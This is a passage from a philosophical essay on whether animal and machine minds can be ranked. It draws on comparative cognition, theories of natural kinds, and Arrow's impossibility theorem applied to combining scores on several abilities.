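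Monkeys, however, had learned the rule with a single response to the sample and two stimuli. Colombo and Scarf conclude that non-human vertebrates differ in degree rather than in kind, mainly in how carefully an experimenter has to arrange the conditions. This restores a modest ranking, since monkeys learn the rule under a wider range of conditions than pigeons do.

Others reject Macphail's hypothesis. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue from recent work on birds that intelligence does vary between species. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites evidence that monkeys and other non-human primates, but not pigeons, learn visual categories faster when a single feature defines them and the rest can be ignored. A supporter of Macphail can always suggest another contextual variable to explain such a difference, and *Macphail (1987) Revisited* acknowledges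 that the hypothesis may be impossible to disprove. That is a serious weakness. Macphail's evidence gives us good reason to distrust many reported differences, but failing to establish a difference does not show that species are equally intelligent.

Macphail's hypothesis wouldn't eliminate rankings even if it were true. It covers only vertebrates, so it doesn't apply to a comparison between the bee and the monkey. It also still ranks humans above other vertebrates, because Macphail thought an inborn device for acquiring language makes human intelligence superior.

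### The same ability in different species

Comparing memory in two species assumes that memory is the same ability in both. Figdor (2022), in *What Could Cognition Be, If Not Human Cognition?*, thinks that psychologists usually decide this by asking how similar an animal's ability is to ours. She proposes using evolutionary history instead, as biologists do when they compare body parts.

Biologists distinguish a character, a trait that can persist across many species as they evolve, from the form it takes in a particular species. A person's upper left canine tooth and a narwhal's tusk are the same character, although they differ in appearance and purpose. Conversely, things that look or work alike may be different characters, such as the camera-like eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of flies, which evolved separately. No anatomist takes the cat's skull as the standard and calls other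 skulls incomplete. Figdor argues that psychologists treat the human form of an ability as this kind of standard when they say that an animal lacks the "full-fledged" form.

Figdor's example is episodic memory, the memory of events in one's own past. The psychologist Endel Tulving held that only humans have it in full-fledged form, because only humans are aware of themselves as reliving the past. Nicola Clayton and James Russell replied that reliving an event may require only the spatial point of view from which one first experienced it. A bird's memory would then resemble a bird's experience, just as ours resembles human experience. On Figdor's view, "episodic memory" names a character, like "canine tooth", and the human version is one form of it. The dispute then becomes empirical instead of verbal, because researchers would ask whether a jay's memory expresses that character. If it does,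 the jay has episodic memory, however much its version differs from ours.

If jays and humans had evolved their memories separately, this change might make the two count as different abilities even if they worked in much the same way. That is a drawback for someone who wants to predict what a jay will remember, who may care more about how its memory works than about where it came from. The proposal also still allows some rankings. One jay's memory may hold more events than another's, just as a tusk is longer than a human tooth without being a better canine.

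Machines are a harder case because they share no ancestry with us. Figdor remarks that artificial systems need not evolve, so a biologist who attributes cognition to all living things would still have to draw a line, even if a fuzzy one, between the living and the artificial. Suppose a chatbot stores a dated record of each conversation and consults it later. On Figdor's scheme, this ability can't be the same character as human episodic memory, however well it works, just as an aeroplane's wing can't be the same organ as a bird's. Programs have ancestors of a kind, because developers build new ones from old ones, and one could trace an ability through a family of programs. But developers also borrow from unrelated programs, and no program descends from an animal.

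To compare a machine's memory with a jay's, we would have to describe what each one stores, how long it keeps the record, and what it can use the record for. This description needn't treat human memory as the complete version. But it would group abilities by function, a practice Figdor wants to restrict in biology.

### Profiles

Those who reject a single scale still need a way to describe how minds differ. In *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) offer the best-developed model, which profiles minds on several separate dimensions. Their subject is conscious experience, but the format would suit cognition too.

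| Dimension | What varies | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual richness | How finely the animal perceives through a given sense | Can it distinguish very similar stimuli? |
| Evaluative richness | How finely it weighs good against bad | Will it bear more cold for a sweeter drink? |
| Unity | How far its experiences at one moment form a single perspective | Can it use with one eye what it learned with the other? |
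| Temporality | How far its experience connects past, present and future | Does it plan for a future need? |
| Selfhood | How it distinguishes itself from the world | Does a mirror help it find a mark on its body? |

None of these tests proves that an animal is conscious, and Birch and colleagues want several kinds of evidence for each dimension. The results can be intricate. For example, pigeons can transfer what they learn from one eye to the other when they learn it with the lower front part of the visual field, but nearly all fail when the upper or side part is involved.

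Birch and colleagues think the question of whether a human is more conscious than an octopus "barely makes sense". An elephant probably has richer experiences of smell than a person but less detailed visual experiences, and adding the two together would hide the difference. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* applies the scheme to crows and their relatives and finds that they stand out for temporality, even compared with humans. It also reports that precise values are hard to assign, so the profiles are rough for now.

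Somebody also has to choose the dimensions. *All animals are conscious in their own way* describes a rival scheme by Dung and Newen that has ten dimensions instead of five. Human experience can influence the choice. Our experience is highly unified, so we naturally treat more unity as better, but an octopus whose arms work partly on their own may have little use for it. A profile still depends on such judgements, but it lets readers see them more easily than a single total would.

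### Survival as a measure of success

A profile doesn't rank minds overall, and some people would still like a neutral measure that does. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that we rate general intelligence highly because we judge success by its products, such as technology. He proposes judging success by how long a lineage has lasted instead. Cyanobacteria have existed for roughly three billion years. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which has endangered itself with nuclear weapons.

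Persistence is a fairer test of evolutionary success than intelligence because it doesn't assume that intelligence is what matters, but for the same reason it doesn't measure cognition. Klotz credits these long survivals to traits such as efficient metabolism, robust reproduction and tolerance of changing conditions. He also cites a finding that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. In a ranking by persistence, slow-breeding species would therefore be placed lower for that trait, whatever their cognitive abilities.

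Klotz's comparison is also uneven because it sets one species, *Homo sapiens*, against the whole group of horseshoe crabs. Vertebrates, which include humans, are at least as old as horseshoe crabs, and all living lineages descend from the same early life. Horseshoe crabs stand out because their bodies have changed so little, but that need not be evidence about their minds.

### Ranking in one respect

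Hodos and Campbell's argument means that we can't read a ranking of living species as a record of history, but we can still rank them, just as one cousin can be taller than another though neither descends from the other. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon remarked that nobody would rank dolphins, rabbits, moles, horses, bats and gibbons on one scale of locomotion. *Reconsidering the evolution of brain, cognition, and behavior in birds and mammals* responds that we can still measure their speed or endurance, which matter when one animal is chasing another.

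Most critics of the ladder make such comparisons themselves. Bräuer and colleagues report that wolves do better than dogs at finding hidden food. Birch and colleagues hope for tests that would rank species on each of their dimensions, and they allow some wider rankings. For example, they divide the richness of vision into how much an animal takes in at once, how fine a difference it can see and how well it sorts what it sees into categories. They say that a species that does better than another on all three has richer visual experience overall. Macphail thought it reasonable to call one species more intelligent than another if it could solve a wider range of problems, even if the two had evolved along quite different paths.

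If one mind could rank above another only by at least matching it in every respect, neither the bee nor the monkey would rank above the other, because each does better at something. The same test applies to more distant pairs, such as slime moulds and chimpanzees. In *Differences Teach Us More Than Similarities*, Reber insists that cognition can be compared without a human template, just as biologists can compare thigh bones without a standard thigh bone. He still says that slime moulds, which have no neurons, are "of course not" as complex as chimpanzees. Few would dispute that judgement about complexity, but to conclude that the chimpanzee's mind is more advanced in every respect, we would also have to check that the slime mould does nothing better.

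## The view that a classification is worth what it predicts

A keeper who wants to know what the bee or the monkey will do next needs projectible categories, which let her infer what she hasn't seen from what she has. Deciding that neither animal ranks above the other doesn't help her. Some philosophers of science would judge any classification of minds by how well it supports such inferences, whether or not its categories form a ranking.

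### Green and grue

Some categories are useless for prediction, and it is hard to say why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains the problem as the philosopher posed it in the 1950s. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is evidence that all copper does. But learning that one man in a room is a third son gives us no evidence that all the other men there are too, although the two inferences have the same form.

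Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and therefore also grue, so the evidence that all emeralds are green is equally evidence that all emeralds are grue. Yet the two hypotheses conflict about an emerald first examined in 2101, which would have to be blue to be grue.

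The form of a definition can't show which categories are safe to use. "Grue" has a date in its definition and "green" doesn't, but that depends on which words we start with. Goodman showed this by adding the word "bleen", which covers blue things examined before 2100 and green things not examined by then. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", which for them would mean "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen".

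Goodman's own solution appeals to habit. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so "green" is better entrenched, and when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one with the better entrenched terms. This is a fair description of what people do, but it is less reassuring when the old categories are in doubt, as they are with minds. "Higher animal", for example, was thoroughly entrenched long before Hodos and Campbell criticized the idea of a ladder of nature.

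### What holds a category together

The philosopher Richard Boyd argues in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991) that a category is good for prediction only if it follows the causal structure of the world, so we have to discover its definition by investigation. He starts from John Locke, who held that nature makes things similar but that sorting them into kinds is "the workmanship of the understanding". Suppose every sample of some substance has dissolved in acid because of its microscopic structure. We have reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think it shares that structure. If we drew the boundaries of the category arbitrarily, we have no reason to think it does, and even a guess would be groundless.

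Many of the kinds he had in mind are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Chickenpox, for example, usually brings an itchy rash, fever, aches and loss of appetite, and one virus causes them all. A doctor who has seen only the rash can predict the fever, and a patient who keeps her appetite can still have chickenpox. By contrast, whatever makes one man in a room a third son does not tend to make the other men there third sons.

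This doesn't quite answer Goodman. We believe emeralds won't turn blue in 2100 because we know of nothing that would change them, but we learned what causes what by making predictions with words like "green". Boyd's proposal is more useful for choosing between categories that scientists actually dispute, because they can look for causes that would make each category's properties occur together.

Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, say that the cluster theory is becoming the received view of natural kinds, but object that it neglects many of them. Khalidi, in *Cognitive Kinds*, relaxes the theory by dropping its requirement of a mechanism. He thinks of a kind as a node in a causal network, meaning a property or set of properties with systematic causal links to others. P. D. Magnus is more permissive still. Atomic number unites all samples of gold, a virus unites cases of chickenpox,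 and common ancestry may unite chimpanzees. Magnus thinks these kinds are alike in that some science can't do without them.

For Magnus, a natural kind is a category that is indispensable for successful prediction and explanation in some scientific domain, where a domain is a collection of objects and phenomena. A category is indispensable if no other category would support those predictions and explanations as well. "Cuttlefish" is a natural kind in biology, where many successful generalisations depend on it, but not in physics, where none do.

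### Boyle on disputes that stall

Boyle (2023), in *Disagreement & classification in comparative cognitive science*, uses Magnus's account to explain why arguments about animal and machine minds so often get nowhere. Alexandria Boyle, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, finds the same four steps in many of them:

1. Researchers observe something that suggests a non-human has a capacity that humans have.
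2. Sceptics point out ways in which it differs, or might differ, from the human capacity, and conclude that the non-human lacks it.
3. Optimists accept the differences but reply that the sceptics have defined the capacity too narrowly.
4. The argument stalls, because nobody can say how to choose between the definitions or what depends on the choice.

In 2011, researchers reported that rats free a trapped cagemate, sometimes to their own disadvantage, and took this as evidence of something like empathy. Sceptics wanted proof that the rats act only when the cagemate is distressed, and that they would do something else, such as move away, if that would relieve the distress better. Someone who credits the rats with empathy can answer that people don't meet this standard either. A person may feel moved to hug a friend even though the hug will upset the friend more, and we would still call that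 empathy.

AlphaGo is a similar case. In 2016 this Go program beat the champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game, which commentators agreed no human would have played, proved crucial. Many called the move creative. AlphaGo chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, much as people try out ideas in imagination. But it can't apply what it has learned even to minor variants of Go, and sceptics think creativity requires a more general understanding. Optimists reply that a person can be creative in one field and not in others.

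Boyle proposes reading the question "do non-humans have this capacity?" as "does their capacity fall into the same natural kind as ours?" The answer then depends on which way of grouping capacities leads to the best predictions and explanations. This reading also suggests why people with the same evidence disagree. Natural kinds belong to domains, and the two sides may be considering different domains.

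Polar bears show how this can happen. Brown bears on three Alaskan islands descend from both polar bears and brown bears and can breed with either. A geneticist studying how traits spread through breeding populations has reason to count them as polar bears, but an ecologist has reason not to, because they live as brown bears do. If the two scientists stopped using the words "polar bear", their disagreement might disappear. Boyle would still keep the words, because giving the two categories unrelated names would hide that both scientists set out to explain what the big white bears of the Arctic have in common.

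Empathy may likewise need to be classified differently for different research questions. A medical researcher who wants to understand disorders of human empathy needs animals in which it has a similar biological basis. Someone tracing how empathy arose in our ancestors needs to know which animals inherited it from a common ancestor. A researcher asking what conditions make empathy evolve would be more interested in a distant relative that faced the same pressures. If crows comforted each other, for example, they would be excellent subjects for this last researcher, though poor ones for the medical researcher.

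Boyle argues that the definition of a capacity in human psychology can't settle how to classify similar capacities in animals and machines. Boyle's example is mental simulation, the ability to run through events in the mind. In people it depends heavily on the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain. Cuttlefish and AlphaGo have no hippocampus, so by the standards of human psychology their versions almost certainly fall outside the category. But anyone who asked whether a cuttlefish can simulate events already knew this, and must have had a broader category in mind.

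To find out whether a dispute is of this sort, Boyle would ask each side why it wants to know. If neither side has a domain in mind, the question has no definite answer yet. If they have different domains in mind, both may be right. If they share a domain, they probably have a real disagreement, which further experiments can often resolve. The diagnosis is plausible, but it rests on examples, and nobody has counted how many actual disputes it fits. It may not fit the dispute about rats very well, because the sceptics described an experiment that would have changed their minds, which suggests that the two sides disagreed partly about what rats do.

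The procedure also starts from humans. Boyle requires any kind that we find to include the familiar human cases, because otherwise we would be talking about something else. This influences which capacities researchers look for, and they never consider one that humans lack. But the theory of kinds doesn't require this starting point. A biologist could begin with bat echolocation and ask whether dolphin echolocation belongs to the same kind.

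### Buckner on cognition itself

In *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, Buckner applies the cluster theory to cognition as a whole. Comparative psychologists have long tried to distinguish cognitive processes from reflexes, instincts and simple associative learning. Buckner collected the tests they use, rather than defining the difference himself, and found that these tests cover eight kinds of flexibility.

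| Kind of flexibility | Example of a test or result |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to context | Vervet monkeys that hear an eagle alarm leave the treetops if they are up a tree, but hide deeper if they are in a bush |
| Speed | After many two-choice problems, monkeys learned each new one almost at once |
| Forming classes | Pigeons trained on several triangles stopped responding abruptly, not gradually, as shapes became less triangular |
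| Grasping abstract relations | A chimpanzee completed analogies such as "banana is to banana peel as orange is to orange peel" |
| Combining the senses | Horses looked longer when a familiar horse walked out of sight and a loudspeaker then played another horse's call |
| Inhibition | Can the animal drop a learned choice when the reward moves to the other option? |
| Putting things in order | Can it work out that B comes before D from training on neighbouring pairs? |
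| Forming expectations | Rooks looked longer at pictures of an object floating without support |

In the ordering test, an experimenter trains an animal on the pairs AB, BC, CD and DE, always rewarding the choice of the earlier letter, and then offers B and D together for the first time. The two letters have brought a reward equally often, so an animal that relied only on past reward would have no preference. If it prefers B, it has probably combined the pairs into a series.

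Buckner compares "cognition" to "metal" to answer a sceptic who says these abilities have nothing in common except that mid-twentieth-century behaviourists couldn't explain them. Gold, iron and lithium differ in many ways, and mercury is a liquid at room temperature, but most metals are shiny, dense and good conductors. People grouped metals together long before chemists traced these shared properties to the way metals' outer electrons behave. That behaviour also explains why metals differ in conductivity and melting point. Cognition could be a similarly broad kind, with memory for events and the ability to form concepts as narrower kinds within it.

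This is right only if something causes the eight properties to occur together. He cites reviews that found correlations among several such abilities across birds and mammals, but calls the evidence as a whole inconclusive. One possible cause is the hippocampus and the areas around it, which specialise in learning how stimuli are related. Bees and octopuses have structures that some researchers consider similar. The other is a pattern of connections that many brain networks might share. Neither is well established, because the size of the hippocampus accounts for only 11.5% of the variation in cognitive ability, and measures of connection vary continuously, so they may show a gradual change instead of a boundary.

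Khalidi argues that we shouldn't expect cognitive categories to match brain structures neatly. Insect and vertebrate eyes have different structures but the same function, and a single structure can take on a new function, as feathers did when animals that had used them for warmth began to fly with them. He thinks cognitive functions and brain structures are related in the same loose way. Imaging studies have linked the hippocampus to attention, perception and language as well as to memory and navigation. He also argues that a creature's surroundings and history partly determine which cognitive function its brain is performing, and neuroscientists rarely classify brain processes by either. If he is right, a bee and a monkey could share a cognitive kind without sharing the mechanism that produces it. A stricter reading of the cluster theory would require a common mechanism, though Buckner allows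 that researchers might find one if they describe it abstractly enough.

Buckner's proposal is of practical use even while the mechanism is uncertain. One group of modellers showed that a network based on the hippocampus and surrounding areas could pass the B-and-D test, and presented this as an explanation that doesn't involve cognition. Buckner argues that because such a network learns combinations of stimuli, an animal built like it should also show many of the other kinds of flexibility. The model may therefore describe how cognition works rather than show that it is absent.

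Things can belong to the kind to different degrees, but that doesn't put them in a single order. Silver conducts electricity better than iron but melts at a lower temperature, and chemists don't call either metal more advanced.

### What "episodic memory" would predict about a jay

Jays hide food in many places and come back for it later. Suppose one hides worms and nuts, and returns to the worms after a few hours but to the nuts after several days, when the worms will have rotted. It seems to remember what it hid, where, and when, which is how Buckner describes episodic memory. But a simpler ability would produce the same behaviour. The jay's memories might fade at a steady rate, and it might have learned to look for worms only while the memory of hiding them is strong.

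If the label "episodic memory" is worth using, it should let us predict things that the worms and nuts haven't already shown. We might predict, for example, that:

- a jay that learns that worms keep for longer than it expected will go back for worms it has already hidden;
- it can use details that didn't matter at the time, such as which other jay was nearby;
- damage to its hippocampus will harm its memory for particular hiding places more than its habits, since birds and mammals inherited this structure from a common ancestor.

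An ecologist may want to know how much hidden food jays recover and how many seeds they leave to sprout. The first prediction matters to her because a warm autumn could change how fast worms rot, but the third hardly matters. A researcher who hopes to test treatments for human memory loss on jays needs the third prediction to hold, and probably the second, but the seeds are irrelevant to him. If the first prediction came true and the third failed, the ecologist could keep using the label and the memory researcher should stop, and neither would be wrong about jays.

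Either of them should also drop the label if it adds nothing to the predictions. Suppose twenty of forty species pass the worm-and-nut test, and fifteen of those twenty can also use details that didn't matter at the time. If fifteen of the twenty species that failed can do so too, passing the first test is no guide to passing the second, but if only five can, the label is informative. Even then, a narrower category such as "remembers places" might predict the result equally well, in which case the broader one would not be a natural kind for this purpose by Magnus's standard.

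Researchers have already faced this choice with insight, the sudden solution of a problem after a period of being stuck. They looked for it in animals, and critics explained the apparent cases by ordinary associative learning. One of those critics then explained people's behaviour in a classic test of insight in the same way. Other psychologists suggested that the "aha!" feeling is only a reaction to thoughts that suddenly come more easily. Boyle describes three ways to respond:

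- We could say that insight doesn't exist, as chemists say of phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things.
- We could accept that the sudden solutions are real but too varied to form a kind, and study each way of solving problems separately.
- We could keep the word for the "aha!" feeling, in which case the experiments on animals looked for the wrong thing.

The second suits someone who wants to understand problem solving, and the third suits someone who wants to understand the feeling of insight. The search for insight in animals was useful under every option, because it helped show that the human category had problems.

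### Do our interests decide the answer?

The ecologist and the memory researcher can classify the same jay differently, so the classification may seem to depend on us. The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall raises this objection to Magnus's view, arguing that scientists with other interests would have other natural kinds. Boyle replies that our interests determine which domains we study, and so which kinds we discover, but not what the kinds are. Living things would exist even if nobody cared about biology, and sorting some of them as cuttlefish would still be the best way to make predictions about them. Khalidi likewise holds that our interests only select which causal structures we look at, except where people are part of the process.

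The reply succeeds once someone has chosen a question. The ecologist's wishes can't make her category predict well, since the jays may ignore the worms she expected them to retrieve. This is an advantage over Legg and Hutter's measure, where changing the reference machine could reverse a ranking and no observation would count against either machine.

The reply is weaker on how we mark out a domain. If any collection of phenomena can count as one, someone could choose "behaviour that reminds people of themselves", and "human-like" might well be indispensable there. Boyle's account allows this, though it does make the choice explicit. "More advanced" could be justified in the same way. A researcher would have to say what she wants to predict and show that knowing which of two animals is more advanced helps her predict it better than a list of their separate abilities would.

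### Would mechanisms do better?

Some comparative psychologists prefer to ask about component mechanisms rather than whole capacities. They would break episodic memory into its mechanisms and ask which of these a jay has, expecting to find some and not others. This approach is attractive because the question "does the jay have episodic memory?" invites a yes or a no, when the jay may have it only in part.

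Boyle gives three reasons why the old disputes would return. First, to break a capacity into parts, researchers must agree on what the capacity is, which is often what they were arguing about. Second, there is probably no single correct way to divide it. Third, it is as hard to say whether two species share a mechanism as whether they share a capacity. A jay's memory and a person's will differ in many ways if they are described cell by cell, but they may be the same if described as a process that stores an event with its time and place. How much detail to include depends on what one wants to predict, so researchers would again have to choose a domain.

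This shows that studying mechanisms doesn't avoid questions of classification, but some questions about mechanisms are easier to settle than the ones they replace. For example, an experimenter can check whether a jay's memory of hiding a worm simply fades. If it does, a jay that hid its worms long ago should treat them as rotten even after learning that worms keep well. Boyle agrees that such evidence is often critical in deciding whether an animal has a capacity, and adds in *Don't Ask* that classifying capacities makes sense only when it serves some further theoretical interest. The same is true of classifying mechanisms. A memory researcher needs to know whether the jay's memories fade or include something like a date, but an ecologist may not, if both mechanisms leave the same seeds in the ground.

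## Whether several abilities can be combined into one ranking

People who call one mind more advanced than another are usually considering several abilities, and they have to decide what to do when each mind is better at a different one. An ecologist who wants to know how much hidden food jays recover, by contrast, may need to measure only their memory.

### Comparisons that need no weights

Suppose researchers test three systems, which could be animals or programs, and score each from 0 to 10 on three abilities.

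| System | Learning speed | Memory | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 4 |

One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one, so A and B each dominate C. If these are the only abilities that matter, nobody has a reason to rank C above either of them. But neither A nor B dominates the other, because A learns faster and plans better while B remembers more. Dominance therefore gives only a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs uncompared.

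Longer lists of abilities leave more pairs unranked. If abilities varied independently and never tied, one member of a random pair would dominate the other in one case in four with three abilities, but in only one in 512 with ten. Dominance will be more common if abilities tend to rise together. The ranking also depends on which abilities are included. If researchers added the ability to find the way home, and C did best at it, A and B would no longer dominate C.

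To compare A with B, we can give each ability a weight and take the weighted average.

| Weights (learning, memory, planning) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 6.0 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 6.75 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 5.25 | 6.25 | 3.25 |

C comes last under any positive weights, but the order of A and B depends on the weights. A is three points ahead of B on learning, four behind on memory and one ahead on planning, so its overall lead is $3w_L - 4w_M + w_P$, where the three weights add up to 1. A ranks first if memory gets less than 20% of the weight, and B ranks first if memory gets more than about 43%. In between, the order depends on how the remaining weight is split between learning and planning. People who disagree about the exact weights can therefore still agree on the ranking, for example if they all give memory less than 20%.

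Using equal weights still involves a choice, because the result depends on how researchers divide up the abilities. If they split memory into two tests, and A scored 3 on both and B scored 7 on both, equal weights on the four tests would put B ahead by 6.25 to 5.25, the same result as giving memory a weight of one half. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI counts long-term memory storage and retrieval separately, which gives long-term memory a fifth of the total.

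### When scores give only an order

Averaging scores makes sense only if the gaps between them mean something. Often a researcher knows only that B remembers more than A, and A more than C. Scores that record only this order are ordinal, and the scale can be stretched in any way that preserves it. Memory scores of 2, 3 and 7 for C, A and B could therefore just as well be 2, 3 and 10. With equal weights, that change raises B's average from 6 to 7 and puts B ahead of A. Stretching the learning scale instead, so that A's score rises from 9 to 12, would put A ahead. The order of the averages thus reflects the choice of scale rather than the systems. Dominance avoids this problem because stretching a scale never changes which system is better at an ability.

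We could avoid averages by treating the abilities as voters. Each ability "votes" for the system that is better at it, and the system with more votes ranks higher. A beats B by two votes to one, and both beat C by three to none. But with other scores this method breaks down. Suppose that three more systems come out as follows:

| Ability | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | P | Q | R |
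| Memory | Q | R | P |
| Planning | R | P | Q |

Suppose P beats Q on learning speed and planning, Q beats R on learning speed and memory, and R beats P on memory and planning. If winning on two of the three abilities makes one more advanced, then P is more advanced than Q, Q than R, and R than P. But "more advanced than" can't form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in elections in 1785.

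Requiring a larger majority wouldn't solve the problem. With ten systems and ten abilities, we can arrange the scores in the same circular pattern so that each system beats the next on nine of the ten abilities, and the last also beats the first on nine.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other method would do better. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts, he was still a graduate student when he proved that none would, if it had to meet a few conditions that look modest. Arrow was thinking of people's preferences, but the theorem applies equally to abilities. The conditions then become:

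- The method works for every possible pattern of scores.
- It always ranks all the systems, perhaps with ties but never in a cycle.
- If one system beats another on every ability, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two systems depends only on how those two compare on each ability, and not on any other system.
- No ability is a dictator, meaning that whichever of two systems is better at it always ranks higher, whatever their other scores.

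If there are at least three systems and two or more abilities, and the scores are only ordinal, no method meets all five.

The least obvious condition is that the order of two systems should not depend on which other systems are tested. Suppose researchers compare systems on learning, planning and memory, and give each system a point for every system it beats on each ability. A learns and plans better than B, B has a better memory than A, and C is worst at all three, so A has five points, B four and C none. The researchers then test D and E, which learn and plan worse than C but have better memories than A and worse ones than B. A's total rises to nine and B's to ten, so B overtakes A although neither has changed.

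Morreau's short proof in *It Simply Does Not Add Up* (2010) begins with a system X that is either best or worst at each ability. X must rank at the very top or the very bottom overall. If it didn't, some system Y would rank at least as high as X, and X would rank at least as high as another system Z. We could then rearrange the scores so that Z beat Y on every ability, without moving X past either of them. X's overall ranking against Y and Z would not change, so Y would still rank at least as high as Z, even though Z was better at every ability.

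Next, suppose X starts out worst at every ability and we make it best at them one at a time. X begins at the bottom of the overall ranking and ends at the top. Since it can't rank anywhere in between, a change in a single ability must move it from bottom to top. To see why that ability is a dictator, suppose Y is better than Z at it. We place X between them on that ability, above both on the abilities we changed earlier, and below both on the rest. Y now compares with X as it did just before the jump, when X was at the bottom, so Y ranks above X. X compares with Z as it did just after the jump, when X was at the top, so X ranks above Z. Y therefore ranks above Z, even if Z is better at every other ability.

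### Too few rules or too many

*Theory Choice and Social Choice* (Okasha, 2011) applies Arrow's theorem to the choice between scientific theories. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists share criteria such as accuracy and simplicity but can reasonably weigh them differently, so no single rule is right. Okasha points out that Arrow's theorem raises a different problem from Kuhn's, because it may leave no acceptable rule rather than too many.

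One could accept a dictator, as a strict empiricist might by always preferring the theory that fits the data better and using simplicity only to break ties. The ranking by computational architecture similarly places the monkey's laminated brain above the bee's, whatever else the bee does better. Okasha objects that data contain errors, so a slightly better fit may mean nothing. Scores on a learning test also contain errors, yet if learning speed were the dictator, a lead of a tenth of a point would outweigh any difference in memory and planning.

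In *Multidimensional Adjectives*, D'Ambrosio and Hedden consider what the theorem implies for ordinary words such as "healthier". Whether Suzy is healthier than Bill depends on their hearts, muscles and bones, freedom from disease and so on. If no acceptable rule combined these, "healthier" would make sense only in one respect at a time. They find this implausible because people use the word for overall health without apparent trouble. They think it more likely that several rules are acceptable, which makes "healthier" vague.

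They illustrate the vagueness with a series of possible Suzys, all with somewhat worse muscles and bones than Bill. The first also has a worse heart than Bill, each later one has a slightly better heart than the one before, and the last has a much better heart than Bill. The first Suzy is less healthy than Bill and the last is healthier, but there is no obvious point at which the answer changes. Similarly, if we raised B's memory step by step and left A unchanged, there would probably be no obvious point at which B became more advanced. This also suggests that A and B aren't exactly equal, even though both score 6.0. If they were, raising A's learning score from 9 to 9.1 would make A more advanced, and few people would be confident of that.

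The linguist Galit Sassoon suggested that one person is at least as intelligent as another if the first reaches a certain threshold on at least as many dimensions as the second. With a threshold of 4, A and C both pass on learning speed and planning and fail on memory, so they would be equally intelligent, even though A is better at all three. D'Ambrosio and Hedden reject the proposal because it allows such results.

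### Richer scales

Arrow's theorem assumes ordinal scores, but measuring abilities on interval scales isn't enough to avoid it. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the gaps between values are meaningful but the unit and the zero point are arbitrary. If only the scores of A and B may affect their order, we have just two numbers for each ability. By changing the unit and the zero point, we can turn A's 9 and B's 6 into any other two numbers in the same order, so the only information left is that A is ahead.

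Okasha, following the economist Amartya Sen, explains that we also need a way to compare gaps on different abilities, for example by treating three points of learning speed as worth two points of memory. Weighted averages then become meaningful and meet the rest of Arrow's conditions. This avoids Arrow's problem, but many different sets of weights meet the conditions, so we still face Kuhn's problem of how to choose among them.

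Some abilities can be measured on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, as length does. The number of items an animal can remember is one example. D'Ambrosio and Hedden report that if all the scores are of this kind and none is negative, we can multiply them instead of adding them. Changing units then doesn't affect the ranking, because measuring memory in minutes instead of hours multiplies everyone's total by 60. If we treat the scores in the example as ratio scores, A's product is 162, B's is 210 and C's is 40, so B ranks first. However, exponents act as weights when scores are multiplied, and they can change the ranking. Squaring the scores for learning speed puts A ahead of B, by 1,458 to 1,260. Multiplication also gives a total of zero to any system that scores zero on a single ability, so if the list included reading, a honeybee's total would be zero however well it navigated.

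Real lists of abilities are likely to mix types of scale. The number of trials an animal needs to learn something has a true zero, but a grade for how abstract a rule it can grasp may give only an order. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya that seems to make combining such scores even harder. The theorem adds the condition that a very small change in a score shouldn't overturn a clear ranking. If the scores come from different types of scale that can't be compared with each other, any method that meets this and the other conditions must ignore all but one group of abilities.

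Hedden and Nebel reply that such theorems rely on confusing two kinds of change. If every memory score doubles, the researcher may have switched to a smaller unit, or every system may really remember twice as much. A change of unit shouldn't affect the ranking, but a real change in memory may. We could therefore decide that remembering one more item makes up for needing five more trials to learn, and express this in any units we like. This seems right, and it means the theorems don't rule out an overall ranking. But Hedden and Nebel don't try to determine which exchange rates between abilities are correct, and their solution allows a great many.

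### Restricted patterns and incomplete rankings

Another option is to require a method to work only for some patterns of scores. With three systems, an odd number of abilities and no tied scores, majority voting can't produce a cycle if at least one system never comes last. P, Q and R fail this condition because each comes last once, whereas A never comes last. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) applies this approach to AI models compared on several measures, and looks for patterns of scores that guarantee a coherent ranking.

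D'Ambrosio and Hedden note that very high verbal intelligence with very poor spatial reasoning may be rare enough in people to ignore, but that many milder restrictions on the possible combinations still lead to impossibility results. With machines, it is also risky to rule out unusual combinations in advance, as GPT-5's uneven profile shows. And even if abilities follow a pattern that prevents cycles in the ranking, that doesn't show that each ability should count equally.

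We can also accept an incomplete ranking. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) does this for optimisers, programs that search for the best solution to a problem, though it reports that researchers comparing them usually aim for one complete ranking despite Arrow's theorem. D'Ambrosio and Hedden think that dominance alone leaves too many pairs uncompared for words like "healthy". Under dominance, a system that was far better at nine abilities and slightly worse at the tenth would not rank above its rival. We can compare some of these pairs by agreeing on a range of weights, such as less than a fifth for memory, and ranking one system above another only if it wins throughout that range.

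### Where the weights come from

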